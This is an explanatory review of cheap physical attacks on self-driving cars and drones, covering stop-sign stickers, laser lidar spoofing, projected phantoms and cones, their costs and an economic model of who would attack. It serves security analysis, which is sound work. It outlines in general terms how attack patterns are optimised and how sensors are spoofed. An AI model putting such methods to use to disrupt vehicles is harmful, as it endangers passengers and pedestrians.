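# Cheap physical attacks on autonomous systems: what they cost, who can mount them and whether the low price raises the threat

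## What a physical adversarial attack is and how its cost is counted

A physical adversarial attack is a change to the physical world, or a signal aimed at a sensor, meant to make a machine misperceive its surroundings. The machine can be a self-driving car, a delivery robot or a drone. The change can be a sticker that makes software misread a stop sign, or something as crude as a traffic cone on the bonnet of a robotaxi. The attacker alters what the machine's sensors receive, without tampering with its computers.

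Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a type of review article in computer security), gathered 48 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on the perception of road vehicles, all from 2019 to 2025. These attacks are worrying partly because they are cheap. Paper, tape and cones cost very little, and if they can stop or crash a vehicle, many people might be able to do serious harm. Whether they can depends on what an attack requires besides money and on what the attacker gets from it.

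### How the machine perceives

A perception system is the sensors and software a machine uses to detect and identify what is around it. Cameras supply flat images. They are cheap and good at capturing colour and texture, which matters for signs and traffic lights, but they do poorly in the dark. A recognition model, usually a neural network, draws boxes around the objects in each image and gives each box a label and a confidence score.

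Lidar measures distance with laser pulses. The echoes form a three-dimensional cloud of points from which software can work out an object's size, shape and movement. Chi, Msahli and colleagues note in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World* that lidar is expensive and that rain, snow and fog degrade it. Radar does a similar job with radio waves. It copes with bad weather and measures speed well, but gives a coarser picture. The vehicle finds its own position with a satellite-navigation receiver and an inertial unit, which tracks acceleration and rotation and keeps estimating the position when the satellite signal drops out.

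Vehicles increasingly combine several of these sources, a practice called sensor fusion, in the hope that an attacker who fools the camera will still have to fool the lidar. Khan and colleagues warn that the software that combines them can itself become the weak point, but they found only seven papers on attacks against fused systems, and most of those attacks interfere with a single sensor. Attacking several sensors at once requires close synchronisation and expensive hardware.

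The results then go to a planner, the software that predicts how other road users will move and selects a path, and from there to the steering and brakes. Each stage treats the previous stage's output as correct, so a small early error can become a large one later. *SoK* (2025), another review, describes an example in which a patch makes the camera software report an object that does not exist, the planner responds to the object, and the car brakes. The conditions in this example are that the car relies on cameras alone and the false object appears close by.

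Drones often have a simpler set of sensors. Many rely heavily on satellite navigation and inertial sensing, or on the apparent motion of the ground in a camera image, so a false position signal can affect them more than an altered road sign. Patches can also work on drones. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an experiment in which one drone carried a printed pattern into another's field of view and influenced the second drone's flight.

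An outsider can therefore interfere with either the scene in front of the sensor or the signal on its way to the sensor. Anything deeper requires a break-in or help from someone with legitimate access. Much official concern is about these deeper attacks. The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), the EU's coordinated risk assessment, covers 107 risks in seven groups, one of which is sensing systems. It identifies vehicle control and decision-making systems as particularly critical and links attacks on them to loss of life.

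### Patches, false signals and ordinary objects

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to make a recognition model err when the pattern is in view. The standard example is a sticker on a stop sign. The designer starts with an image, calculates which small changes push the model towards the wrong answer, and repeats until the error is reliable. But printing shifts the colours, the light changes, and the car approaches at an angle, so designers optimise the pattern over many simulated conditions at once.

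Sensor spoofing means feeding false signals to a sensor that is working as designed. For example, a transmitter that imitates navigation satellites can make a drone compute a position several streets away from where it is.

Low-tech obstruction means stopping or blinding a machine with ordinary objects and no computation. The cone on the bonnet is one example, and a bag over a camera would be another. Khan and colleagues describe a related class, "physical object attacks", in which things like cones and cardboard exploit a weakness in the system without having been optimised against a model. The border between obstruction and spoofing is sometimes unclear. A strong lamp pointed at a camera sends a signal, but the signal carries no false information, so it makes more sense to treat the lamp as an obstruction.

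Physical attacks differ in the error they are meant to cause as well as in their method. A hiding attack makes a real object, such as a pedestrian or a stop sign, go undetected. An appearing attack makes the machine detect an object that is not there. Other attacks make the model misread a sign it has detected. A car that misses a pedestrian may hit them, while a car that detects a phantom object will usually brake, which is a nuisance on a side street and dangerous in fast traffic.

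### What the attacker has to know

A white-box attack is designed with full knowledge of the target model, including its internal parameters. A black-box attack is designed with no knowledge of the model, and a grey-box attack with partial knowledge, for instance of its architecture but not its parameters. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report from the US standards institute NIST, uses the same division and calls attacks on a finished model's inputs "evasion".

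Chi and colleagues point out that the leading attack methods mostly need white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial vehicles. *Work-in-Progress* (Marchiori, Brighente and Conti, 2024) reviews fourteen published attacks and lists what they assume. Some need the model's parameters. Others need only its outputs, but the attacker must own a copy of the model to query it. Others require the attacker to alter the image after the camera has captured it, which in practice means having already broken into the car's network. Patches on real objects don't require breaking into the network, but the attacker must know which road the target will take and depends on favourable conditions.

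An attacker who doesn't know the car's recognition model usually relies on transfer, meaning that an attack designed on one model also works on another. The attacker builds the patch against an open-source model and hopes the car's model will make the same errors, which it sometimes does. Marchiori and colleagues are sceptical, and cite earlier work in which simple image manipulations, designed without reference to any model, often did better than transferred attacks. If that holds on the road, the sophisticated method is sometimes the worse one, and obstruction with ordinary objects, which requires no model, deserves more attention than its scientific interest would suggest. Marchiori and colleagues also expect that, as automation increases, causing one particular error will stay difficult while simply disabling the car will become easier.

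An attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the intended error. Researchers can measure it on a model, image by image, or on a whole vehicle, by whether it brakes, swerves or drives on. A high success rate on a model does not imply a high one on a vehicle. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found only 21 highly relevant papers for tracing how an altered input leads to failure of the whole system. Of the 48 studies in the review by Khan and colleagues, 15 included real-world testing.

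### Counting the cost

Car engineers already have a way of scoring effort. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the industry's cybersecurity standard, the risk of a threat combines its impact with its feasibility, and feasibility depends on five factors: elapsed time, specialist expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment. The underlying idea comes from an older standard and goes by the name of attack potential, which *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains as the effort a successful attack requires. Each factor carries points, the assessor adds them up, and a low total means an easy attack. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) gives the points for three of the factors:

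| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0; a week 1; a month 4; six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; several experts 8 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |

A total of 13 or less counts as high feasibility, 14 to 19 as medium, 20 to 24 as low, and 25 or more as very low.

The scale has no separate factor for money or the chance of arrest. Price affects the score only through the equipment factor, where *Automotive Hardware Attacks* rates simple debugging tools as standard and laboratory instruments as specialised, partly because of what they cost. Leaving out arrest is reasonable in a tool for car designers, who need to know whether an attack is possible and have no influence on the police. Explaining who attacks and who refrains requires a slightly different set of factors: money, skill, time,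 access and the risk of capture.

An attacker needs *money* for materials, and a serious developer may spend much more. Chi and colleagues consider attackers who can afford the same sensor or car as the target, and observe that simulators and open-source driving software cost less and allow many more trials. The *skill* required varies widely between methods. Placing a cone takes none, but an attack on a fused system may require signal processing, machine learning and automotive engineering, and Khan and colleagues remark that few research groups have all three. The *time* required includes months of development as well as the minutes at the roadside.

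*Access* and *exposure* are easy to overlook because they don't appear in a list of expenses. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) rates published camera attacks under the standard and defines the window of opportunity as the distance between the attacker's equipment and the victim. It places fourteen attacks in the physical scene, nine of them within ten metres and none beyond a hundred. An attacker who has to stand that close to a vehicle with cameras on every side is likely to be recorded. A sticker exposes the attacker less than a laser does, because whoever puts it up can leave before the target arrives.

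Design cost is what it takes to develop an attack once, and unit cost is what each further use takes. The points above show how much the two can differ. Suppose several experts need five months to develop a patch. Time and expertise alone score 17 + 8 = 25, which puts the attack in the very low band before assessors consider access. If the experts then publish the attack in enough detail for a proficient student to repeat it in a day, the same two factors score 0 + 3 = 3, although the ink and paper cost the same. The standard's method allows for this change because assessors rate elapsed time and expertise against what is known on the day of the rating.

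Headline prices for attacks can therefore mislead. A figure of a few dollars is nearly always a unit cost, which gives a newcomer little idea of the work needed beforehand. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) scores attacks one step at a time and rates the whole path as only as feasible as its hardest step. By that rule, a cheap final step doesn't help an attacker who can't complete the design. Publication can remove this obstacle for later attackers if the attack transfers, but a manufacturer's software update may restore part of it by changing the model and forcing a redesign. The attacker also faces exposure at every use, and cheaper printing or lasers do not reduce it.

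### Counting the damage

The mildest outcome is a forced stop, in which the machine halts safely but is out of service. An attacker can cause one without producing a sophisticated false detection. *Beyond Crash* cites work in which seemingly harmless road conditions make a cautious planner stop and stay stopped. The designer would consider this correct behavior, but the operator loses fares and has to send a recovery crew, and the delay could be serious for an ambulance behind the car.

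Property loss and injury come next: a damaged vehicle, stolen cargo, a passenger hurt in sudden braking, or a pedestrian hit because the car failed to detect them. HSToday's *CISA Issues Guidance to Mitigate Threats to Autonomous Vehicles* repeats a list of harms from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ranging from data breaches and supply-chain disruption to loss of life. CISA's *Autonomous Ground Vehicle Security* separates the error from the harm by describing every attack in terms of its vector, target, consequence and outcome. This separation helps because the same phantom obstacle can cause a brief delay or a pile-up, depending on speed and on who is driving behind.

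A common-cause failure, in which one condition makes many machines fail at once, would turn a local nuisance into a public emergency. Cheap physical attacks are not an obvious way to cause one. CISA's guide gives the example of an attacker remotely disabling a whole fleet, which, according to JD Supra's summary, would probably involve administrator access. A cone stops only one car, and a sticker can affect only the vehicles that run the same software and drive past it. False navigation signals come closest to an exception, because one transmitter can reach every receiver within range.

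### Who might do it

Pranksters want a reaction, preferably one they can film. They have an evening and whatever is lying in the street, such as a traffic cone, and making a vehicle stop is enough for them. Activists may use the same cone to draw attention to a grievance about the vehicles or the company behind them. Some will accept arrest as part of the protest, so the risk of being identified deters them much less than it deters others.

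Criminals want money, perhaps from stealing a halted van's cargo or staging a collision to claim insurance. They need a method that works nearly every time and lets them get away. They can also compare it with ordinary methods of theft, none of which requires knowledge of neural networks.

Insurgents are more likely to target a military drone or a guarded vehicle, which is worth many times what the attack costs, so a method that often fails can still be worth using. They have also already accepted far greater dangers than prosecution. States can afford everything on the list, including identical vehicles and teams of specialists, but they also have options that nobody else has. The EU's top risks include governments or militaries pressuring suppliers to plant hidden hardware or software, or to change how a car's automated driving functions. A government that can reach thousands of vehicles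 this way may have little need for stickers.

These groups have very different budgets, but all of them can afford a cone or a printed sheet. If money were the main obstacle, attacks that cost almost nothing should already be frequent, and each drop in price should bring more of them. If the main obstacle is skill, fear of capture, unreliable results or lack of motive, cheaper equipment will change little for most of these people. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence, and the main obstacle may differ between a prankster and an army.

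## The attacker's calculation

Economists who study crime treat an offence as a choice. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they would get from using the same time and resources in another way. Utility means whatever the person values, so it can include revenge, attention or a political cause as well as money. On this view, offenders have much the same motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

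The usual formula contains one uncertainty, the chance of conviction. In the version in an encyclopaedia entry hosted by FindLaw, an offender with income W stands to gain g from the crime, or to lose f if a conviction follows, which happens with probability P. The crime pays if

P·U(W − f) + (1 − P)·U(W + g) > U(W)

where U is utility. An offender who escapes conviction always gets the gain. That is reasonable for a thief who already has the goods, but physical adversarial attacks often fail, so they need a second probability. A simplified rule that includes it is to attack if

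p·B > c + q·L

where p is the chance that the attack succeeds, B is what success is worth to the attacker, c is the cost of the attempt, q is the chance of capture and L is the penalty, including anything else that capture costs, such as a job.

The rule treats a 5 per cent chance of losing $5,000 as no worse than a certain loss of $250, although a cautious person would consider the risk worse. It also gives q and L equal weight, but Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe the probability of conviction deters more than the size of the punishment. All five quantities are the attacker's own estimates, so a teenager who is sure that nobody will catch him sets q at zero even if police statistics show a higher risk.

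The chance of success, p, is easy to overestimate because it is the probability that the attacker achieves their goal, not just that the recognition model makes an error. Suppose the goal is a crash. If a pattern causes a recognition error half the time, the car acts on the error in half of those cases, and another vehicle is in the way 28 per cent of the time, then p is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.07.

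### An invented example

Suppose success is worth $500 to the attacker, the chance of capture is 5 per cent and the penalty is equivalent to $5,000. The expected penalty is then $250. The table uses these invented numbers to show what happens as the cost of the attack falls.

| Cost of the attack | Cost plus expected penalty | Pays if p = 1 (expected benefit $500)? | Pays if p = 0.07 (expected benefit $35)? |
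|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $10,250 | no | no |
| $60 | $310 | yes | no |
| $5 | $255 | yes | no |

If the attack always works, the fall in the cost of materials from $10,000 to $60 makes it worthwhile, and the further fall to $5 doesn't change the decision. If the attack works 7 per cent of the time, it wouldn't be worthwhile even if the materials were free, because the expected penalty alone is about seven times the expected benefit.

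The second price cut still has some effect. Lowering the price from $60 to $5 reduces the break-even value of p from 0.62 to 0.51, which makes the attack profitable for people whose chance of success lies between those two figures. But halving the chance of capture would save the attacker $125, more than twice what the cheaper materials save.

Repeating a losing attack doesn't make it worthwhile either. At a 7 per cent success rate, an attacker needs about fourteen attempts on average to succeed once, and has roughly an even chance of being caught over those fourteen attempts.

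### Who a lower price would bring in

Some people think cheapness makes these attacks much more dangerous. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, opens with a terrorist who carries only electrical tape. A few pieces make a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a green light, and Comiter argues that doing this at the biggest junctions of major cities would cripple the transport system for $1.50.

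The experiment behind this scenario tested only a sign-recognition model, which doesn't control a car's braking. Schneier on Security's *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* (2017) reproduces the abstract of an early version of the paper, in which the researchers made the model misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign in every condition they tested.

Comiter's argument depends less on the price of tape than on how little expertise an attacker would need. He expects sceptics to object that designing such an attack takes expertise, and he answers with the example of deepfakes, fake videos made with machine learning. The underlying technique was at least as sophisticated, but once someone packaged it in a simple app, large numbers of amateurs used it on ordinary computers. Tools for designing attacks on recognition models already existed in 2019, and Comiter thought turning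 them into a one-click program would take a weekend.

In the example, this is the fall from $10,000 to $60, which can change decisions. The comparison with deepfakes is imperfect because an amateur video-maker can see at once whether the result is convincing and can try again in private. Someone with a printed pattern finds out whether it works only when a car drives past, and every trial is public. So a convenient program can greatly lower c while leaving p unknown.

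Comiter's attacker is a terrorist, but Garfinkel warned in MIT Technology Review in 2017 that attackers could also have more ordinary motives. He expected automation to put many drivers out of work and make some of them angry. He imagined a laid-off trucker, a former Uber driver with car payments still to make, or bored teenagers dazzling robotaxis with a powerful laser pointer. He also thought a few accidents would be enough to halt the deployment of driverless vehicles.

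Experience so far doesn't support Garfinkel's view that a handful of crashes would end the industry. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and other companies went on to put robotaxis on city streets. However, the public might react differently to an attack than to an accident, and if Garfinkel is right, B is enormous for anyone who wants the industry gone.

Garfinkel acknowledged that nobody had yet reported a hostile attack on a self-driving vehicle. He compared this to the first online shops, which also had no attackers at the beginning. The comparison is a fair reason not to read too much into the lack of reported attacks, since B is likely to grow as more cars carry more people.

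The view that price is unimportant is hardest to defend for activists and insurgents, because the penalty may hardly matter to them. If L is zero in the example and p = 0.07, the expected benefit is $35, so the attack is worthwhile at $5 but not at $60. This small price cut changes the decision only for someone who values success at between about $71 and $857. Anyone with a stronger motive would have attacked at $60 already, and people who are willing to go to prison or die for a cause presumably have one.

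A low price matters more to a group with a fixed budget. With $600, the group can make ten attempts at $60 each or 120 at $5 each. At p = 0.07, it can expect 0.7 successes in the first case and 8.4 in the second. This lets insurgents with plenty of volunteers do more. It helps a small circle of activists much less, because with a 5 per cent chance of capture per attempt, 120 attempts would also lead to about six arrests, and the group would run out of people before it ran out of money.

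### Easier ways to the same end

Becker's original rule is stricter than the simplified one, because the offence has to be worth more than any other use of the offender's time, including other offences. An attacker who follows it will choose the method with the largest value of p·B − c − q·L. A computed sticker could therefore be worth making if it were the only option, but still be a worse choice than something simpler.

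*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) applied this reasoning to the stop sign. Someone who wants self-driving cars to crash at a particular junction could make a subtle adversarial sign, but that takes effort and expertise, and the pattern may not transfer to the model in the car. They could instead put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Cars will miss a sign on the ground in any light and from any angle, and knocking it over requires no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so designers have to make cars that cope with a missing stop sign anyway.

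In their survey *Adversarial Examples*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) called the economics of such attacks "often mistaken" and considered removing or obscuring the sign an easier choice. They took this point from Gilmer and colleagues, so the survey endorses the argument but adds no independent evidence for it.

Other fields offer similar examples. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) observes that someone who wants to change a patient's diagnosis could manipulate a scan so that software misreads it, but would find it much simpler to edit the medical record. The paper also reviews eight prominent cases, most of which others had presented as real-world attacks on machine learning. It concludes that three were purely academic exercises and that in four a real attacker would not have achieved the presumed goal. None of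 the eight involved a vehicle, so they support the general pattern more than any conclusion about cars.

Putting a sticker on a sign still differs from removing the sign. The stop-sign experiment used changes designed to "mimic vandalism or art" so that a casual observer would pay no attention. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may go undiscovered for longer. But they could not find a realistic case in which the attacker strictly needed the change to be imperceptible.

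People notice a missing stop sign partly because it endangers them too. A comment under the post on Schneier on Security reproduces a 1997 *Washington Post* report about three friends who stole road signs to decorate their home. Soon afterwards, a truck hit a car at a junction where the stop sign was missing, and three teenagers died. A human driver would still recognise a stop sign with stickers on it, so the stickers might stay up for weeks and endanger only self-driving cars and the people around them.

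A durable sticker gives the attacker a new chance with each car that passes, but the attacker risks capture only once, while putting it up. With the original penalty, a $5 sticker and p = 0.07, eight passing cars bring the expected benefit to $280 against a cost of $255, so an attack that was unprofitable becomes profitable.

This result depends on the cars failing independently, and within a single fleet they largely won't. Cars that run the same software tend to read the same sign in the same way, so a pattern that fails on the first car may well fail on all of them. To cause more than one crash, the sticker also has to stay in place after the first, when investigators will look at the junction and a strange pattern on the sign will no longer pass for graffiti.

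The value of disguise depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants a crash and doesn't care who dies has little reason to use a sticker. Activists who want publicity don't need disguise either, since they want people to know why the car stopped, and a cone on the bonnet makes that clear. But someone who wants driverless cars in particular to look unsafe, perhaps a former driver with a grudge or an unscrupulous competitor, needs a method that spares human drivers and leaves the company with the blame. Removing a sign suits that purpose poorly because it endangers human drivers too.

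The argument is also weaker in war. An army that wants to hide a vehicle from a drone has no equivalent of knocking over a sign, and its alternatives are camouflage, jamming or shooting the drone down. Comiter compares attacks on an enemy's recognition systems to radar jamming, which armies use alongside ordinary weapons.

Easier methods can disappear over time. Raff and colleagues expect that if companies concentrate on ordinary security, attacking the model itself will eventually become the easiest route. They treat governments as a special case, because hostile states have the resources to pursue many routes at once. Manufacturers can make a car's computers harder to break into, so that route could close, but stop signs will probably remain easy to knock over.

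### Spreading the cost of design

A computed attack looks expensive if the attacker uses it once and cheap if the attacker uses it often. With design cost D, unit cost u and n uses, the average cost of an attack is

D/n + u

Suppose an attack costs $10,000 to design and $5 for each copy. The average cost per use is $10,005 for a single use, $1,005 for ten, $105 for a hundred and $15 for a thousand. In the first example, with p = 1, an attack paid only if it cost less than $250, so the designer needs 41 uses before the campaign as a whole is worthwhile. If each use carries a 5 per cent risk of capture, the chance of completing all 41 without being caught is about 12 per cent. A lone attacker who has to pay for the design would usually go to prison before recovering the money.

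An attacker who copies a published design avoids this problem because someone else has already paid D, but manufacturers can read the same publication. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender who moves second has a significant advantage, since they can collect samples of a known attack and train the next model on them. An attacker who can study the new model may then find another weakness.

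Comiter is more pessimistic about fixes, arguing that these weaknesses are inherent in the way models learn from data and that nobody can patch them as they would patch a bug. Raff and colleagues recommend retraining a model regularly, for instance every quarter, so that attacks designed against the old version stop working reliably. The two positions are compatible, because retraining can make a particular pattern useless even though the model remains open to others. An attacker who uses a pattern once a week can use it thirteen times before a quarterly update, at an average cost of about $774 per use. Redesigning the pattern may cost less than the first design, but even a tenth of the original price would be far more than the cost of the ink and paper.

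Manufacturers could also try to make the model itself resistant to attack, but this usually makes it somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues calculate that, if every error is equally harmful, the change is worthwhile only when the loss of accuracy is smaller than the model's original accuracy multiplied by the share of inputs that are attacks. If a model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of its inputs are attacks, the loss must be less than 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.95 percentage points, so the resistant version must stay above 94.05 per cent.

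The calculation favours hardening, because it assumes that the hardened model defeats every attack and leaves out the extra cost of training. It also assumes that an error does equal harm whether or not an attack caused it. This is reasonable for stop signs, since missing one is just as dangerous whether the cause is a sticker or a shadow. Attacked road signs must be far rarer than one in a hundred, so a manufacturer could accept only a tiny loss of accuracy in return for protection. A company that cares about safety might therefore choose to leave the weakness in place and rely on maps, other sensors and cautious driving to limit the harm.

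A cone has no design cost to recover and doesn't depend on the details of the model, so retraining the model does little to shorten the cone's useful life.

### One vehicle at a time

However cheap the stickers are, someone has to make a visit to place each one. The harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of attacks, and the operator can remove the early stickers while the attacker is still placing later ones. A common-cause failure, by contrast, stops many vehicles at once, before anyone can respond.

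Stopped cars do more damage in combination, so it matters whether an attack stops them at the same time. *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) models what happens when a hacker disables many cars at once. On a two-lane road, other drivers can get around one stopped car, but two stopped in neighbouring lanes within 14 metres of each other block the road.

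With one stopped car in each lane of a one-kilometre stretch, only one pair could block the road, and the chance that it does is about 3 per cent. With six stopped cars in each lane, there are 36 possible pairs, and the chance of a blockage rises to around 60 per cent. Six times as many cars make a blockage about twenty times as likely, but only if they are all stopped there at the same time.

Vivek and colleagues then applied their formula to the street map of Manhattan. The network broke into separate pieces at about 13 disabled cars per kilometre of lane. With fewer than about 2,500 disabled cars on the whole island, more than 95 per cent of the streets stayed open. In one simulation, though, 2,500 disabled cars blocked over 70 per cent of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park. The model describes the immediate aftermath of a remote hack, before tow trucks arrive. Its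 exact thresholds shouldn't be applied to other kinds of attack, but they show roughly how many cars would have to fail at once to cause a citywide breakdown.

If attackers worked on foot instead, and each cone kept a robotaxi out of action for an hour, keeping 2,500 cars stopped would take 2,500 successful placements an hour. At a 5 per cent chance of capture per placement, that would lead to about 125 arrests an hour. Even then, most of Manhattan's streets would stay open. Comiter's claim that $1.50 of tape could bring a city's transport to a halt leaves out this labour. It also assumes that most cars at the targeted junctions drive themselves and share the same weakness.

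Comiter recognizes the second difficulty, noting that self-driving car companies mostly build their own systems, which limits how far any one attack can spread. He worries about an industry coming to rely on shared models from a single supplier. Shared models would let one pattern work on many companies' cars, spreading the design cost over more targets. The failures still wouldn't be simultaneous, because cars would reach the altered sign one after another.

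A cheap attack might cause a large disruption more directly through the company's own reaction. If one sticker causes a serious crash, the operator may suspend its whole service because it can't tell whether the next car will make the same mistake. The cars would be parked in depots rather than blocking junctions, so the city would keep moving, but an attacker who wanted to hurt the company would have achieved most of their aim.

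## Laboratory and test-track experiments

The attacker's calculation depends heavily on p, the chance that an attack achieves its goal. The only way to estimate p without waiting for real crimes is to carry out the attacks under controlled conditions, which researchers have done since 2015 with lasers, stickers and projectors. Most of these experiments test one of the steps that lead from an altered scene to a crash, and the price usually covers only the equipment for that step.

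### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known experiment used black and white stickers. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, made a recognition model read a real stop sign as a speed limit of 45. They designed the stickers by searching for the pattern that gave the lowest value of

λ × (size of the change) + (printing error) + (average distance from the wanted wrong answer)

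The first term, weighted by λ, keeps the altered area small. The second penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The third averages over many photographed and simulated views of the sign, at different distances and angles and in different light, so that one pattern works throughout a car's approach. Calculating the third term requires access to the model's internals, which makes this a white-box attack. Eykholt and colleagues defended that choice by arguing that an attacker could reverse-engineer a car's model and that defenders should prepare for capable opponents. They call their techniques "low-cost", which is true of the stickers but not of the training in machine learning needed to design them.

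The team tested two models it had built, which were 91 and 95.7 per cent accurate on ordinary signs. The stickers produced the intended error in the first model in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car. They succeeded against the second in 80 per cent of the stationary tests and 87.5 per cent of the frames. A printed poster over the whole sign made the first model misread it in every stationary and drive-by test.

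These rates are per image, but a car uses more than one image to decide whether to stop. If its camera saw the sign for three seconds at 30 frames a second, a misreading rate of 84.8 per cent would leave about 14 of the 90 frames read correctly. A car programmed to stop after a few correct readings would stop, while one that followed the majority would drive on. The experiment didn't test whether a car would stop, because a person was driving.

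Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, made the more basic objection that Eykholt's team had attacked a classifier, which names the sign in a picture consisting almost entirely of that sign. A car needs a detector, which has to find the sign in a whole street scene as well as name it. Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the images and videos from Eykholt's team, and both detected the altered signs about as well as genuine ones.

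Their explanation is that the original experiment cropped each picture closely around the sign and resized it, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle. Detectors draw their boxes less precisely, so the pattern shifts within the box from frame to frame and may stop working as a result. The classifiers also used images only 32 pixels across, so the stickers had fewer pixels to change.

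In *Three Paper Thursday*, a guest post on a security blog, Shepherd reports that the stickers had a success rate of zero against the two detectors. He adds that Eykholt's team altered its training data without saying exactly how, which makes the result hard to reproduce.

Lu and colleagues acknowledged that detectors might not be immune and that nobody had yet shown that they were. They were right to be cautious, because Eykholt's team was already extending its method to YOLO, and a projector experiment in 2021 fooled both a later version of YOLO and a relative of Faster R-CNN. The distinction between classifiers and detectors has held up better than the paper's reassuring title. A sticker that fools one kind of model may not affect another, and whether stickers work on commercial cars is a separate question.

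### The $60 laser

In *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (2015), Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues tested what an outsider with little time and money could do. They assumed an attacker who knows what a sensor is for but not how it works inside, so the attacks were black-box. They used only commodity hardware costing less than $60 to attack a Mobileye driver-assistance camera and an ibeo lidar.

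The camera attack was an obstruction and needed only a laser pointer. The team played dashboard footage to the camera while a simulator supplied a speed of 130 km/h. With the laser on, the system no longer detected the vehicle ahead.

Spoofing the lidar took more work. A lidar calculates distance from the time a pulse takes to return, so a false pulse that arrives late looks like an echo from something further away. The only real object was a wall one metre from the sensor, and the team made copies of it appear at 40, 50 and 70 metres. The lidar's software classified the copies as large unknown objects and sometimes as cars. It tracked them poorly, registering one false wall as three different objects in less than half a second. Because of delays in its equipment, the team couldn't make anything appear closer than 20 metres.

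Petit and colleagues did not use a self-driving car in the experiment or test the attack's range, though the press presented it as a story about cars. Digital Trends' *You can create chaos for a self-driving car for only $60* says the attack could in theory work from up to 100 metres away. Petit and colleagues write that spoofing from a distance would require more detectors and therefore cost more, and that outdoor work on moving vehicles might need additional hardware. They expected similar results outdoors but had not yet tested this.

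The lidar set-up also included an oscilloscope and laboratory pulse generators, which are unlikely to fit in the $60 budget. Digital Trends reports that a cheap computer could do the pulse generator's job, so someone who knows how to make the substitution may well be able to build the device for that price. The device was shown to work on one sensor, indoors, with nothing moving.

Petit and colleagues list three possible aims: causing an accident, forcing a car to stop safely at the roadside, and disrupting traffic. Forcing a stop is by far the easiest to achieve with crude equipment. A false wall at 40 metres only has to look convincing briefly to stop a car that is programmed to be cautious.

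### Projected pictures

A projector can make an object appear without any electronics at the sensor. Nassi, Nassi and colleagues first tried this on the Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on that warns drivers about speed limits and hazards. The device rejected projected signs with the wrong shape but accepted signs in the wrong colours. Americans for Ben-Gurion University's *Drone With a Projector Successfully Trolls Car's AI* (2019) describes a drone that fooled the device by projecting a 90 km/h sign in a 30 km/h zone. The device only informs the driver, who would also have had to believe the false limit for the attack to affect the car.

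In the next experiment, researchers projected "phantoms", flat pictures that the software treats as solid objects, at a Tesla Model X, a car that acts on what it detects. According to the abstract posted by IACR (2020), the cryptology association, phantoms caused the systems under test to brake and steer. Cyber@BGU's *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot* gives the projector's price as $300. The article's writer was less alarmed than the researchers and thought the Tesla mostly responded "pretty reasonably". That seems fair where a car slows down for what looks like a person in the road, though braking could endanger a driver close behind. Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images* describes one case of sudden braking.

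The projection experiments required far less skill than the sticker attacks. Nassi told Threatpost that projecting onto a vertical surface takes no particular effort. To project onto the road, the team had to brighten the image and distort it so that it looked straight to the car's camera. This is ordinary image editing and requires no optimisation or access to the car's model. The attack works because the model is good at recognising people and signs, which also makes it hard to remove the weakness by training. A manufacturer would need some other check, such as a sensor that measures depth.

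An attacker who wants a system to detect a false object can skip the computation and needs much less skill as a result. This shortcut doesn't work for hiding an object, because an ordinary picture won't keep a system from detecting a stop sign unless it covers the sign.

Nassi's team was also unusually explicit about the attacker's exposure. In its abstract, which Security Affairs reproduces, the team wrote that earlier attacks required attackers to give up their anonymity, and that this explains why nobody had yet encountered such attacks in the wild. Using a drone or a hacked digital billboard would let attackers stay away from the scene. In the attacker's rule, the team considered q more important than c. But in the Tesla test an assistant held the projector because of local drone laws, so the test showed that the picture worked but not that the attacker could stay anonymous. Hacking a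 billboard would also reintroduce the need for skill, though of a different kind.

Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *SLAP*, used an office projector worth about $1,500 to cast a computed pattern onto a stop sign. They aimed to hide the sign only while the projector was on, so that an attacker could choose which cars to affect and leave nothing behind. Because projected light mixes with the sign's colour and the surrounding light, they first measured which colours they could produce, then limited the computed pattern to those. Measuring took under two minutes, and computing a pattern for YOLO took less than ten minutes on a powerful graphics card.

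They tested two detectors and the two classifiers from the sticker experiment. In the dimmest indoor setting, the sign went undetected in more than 99 per cent of frames for every model except one detector, Mask R-CNN, which detected it more often at short distances. Between the dimmest and brightest settings, the attack's success rate fell from 99.96 to 12.79 per cent against one classifier and from 100 to 69 per cent against the other. The brightest setting was 600 lux (a measure of light falling on a surface), while a sunny day can reach 18,000. The authors accept that the attack is impractical in bright conditions.

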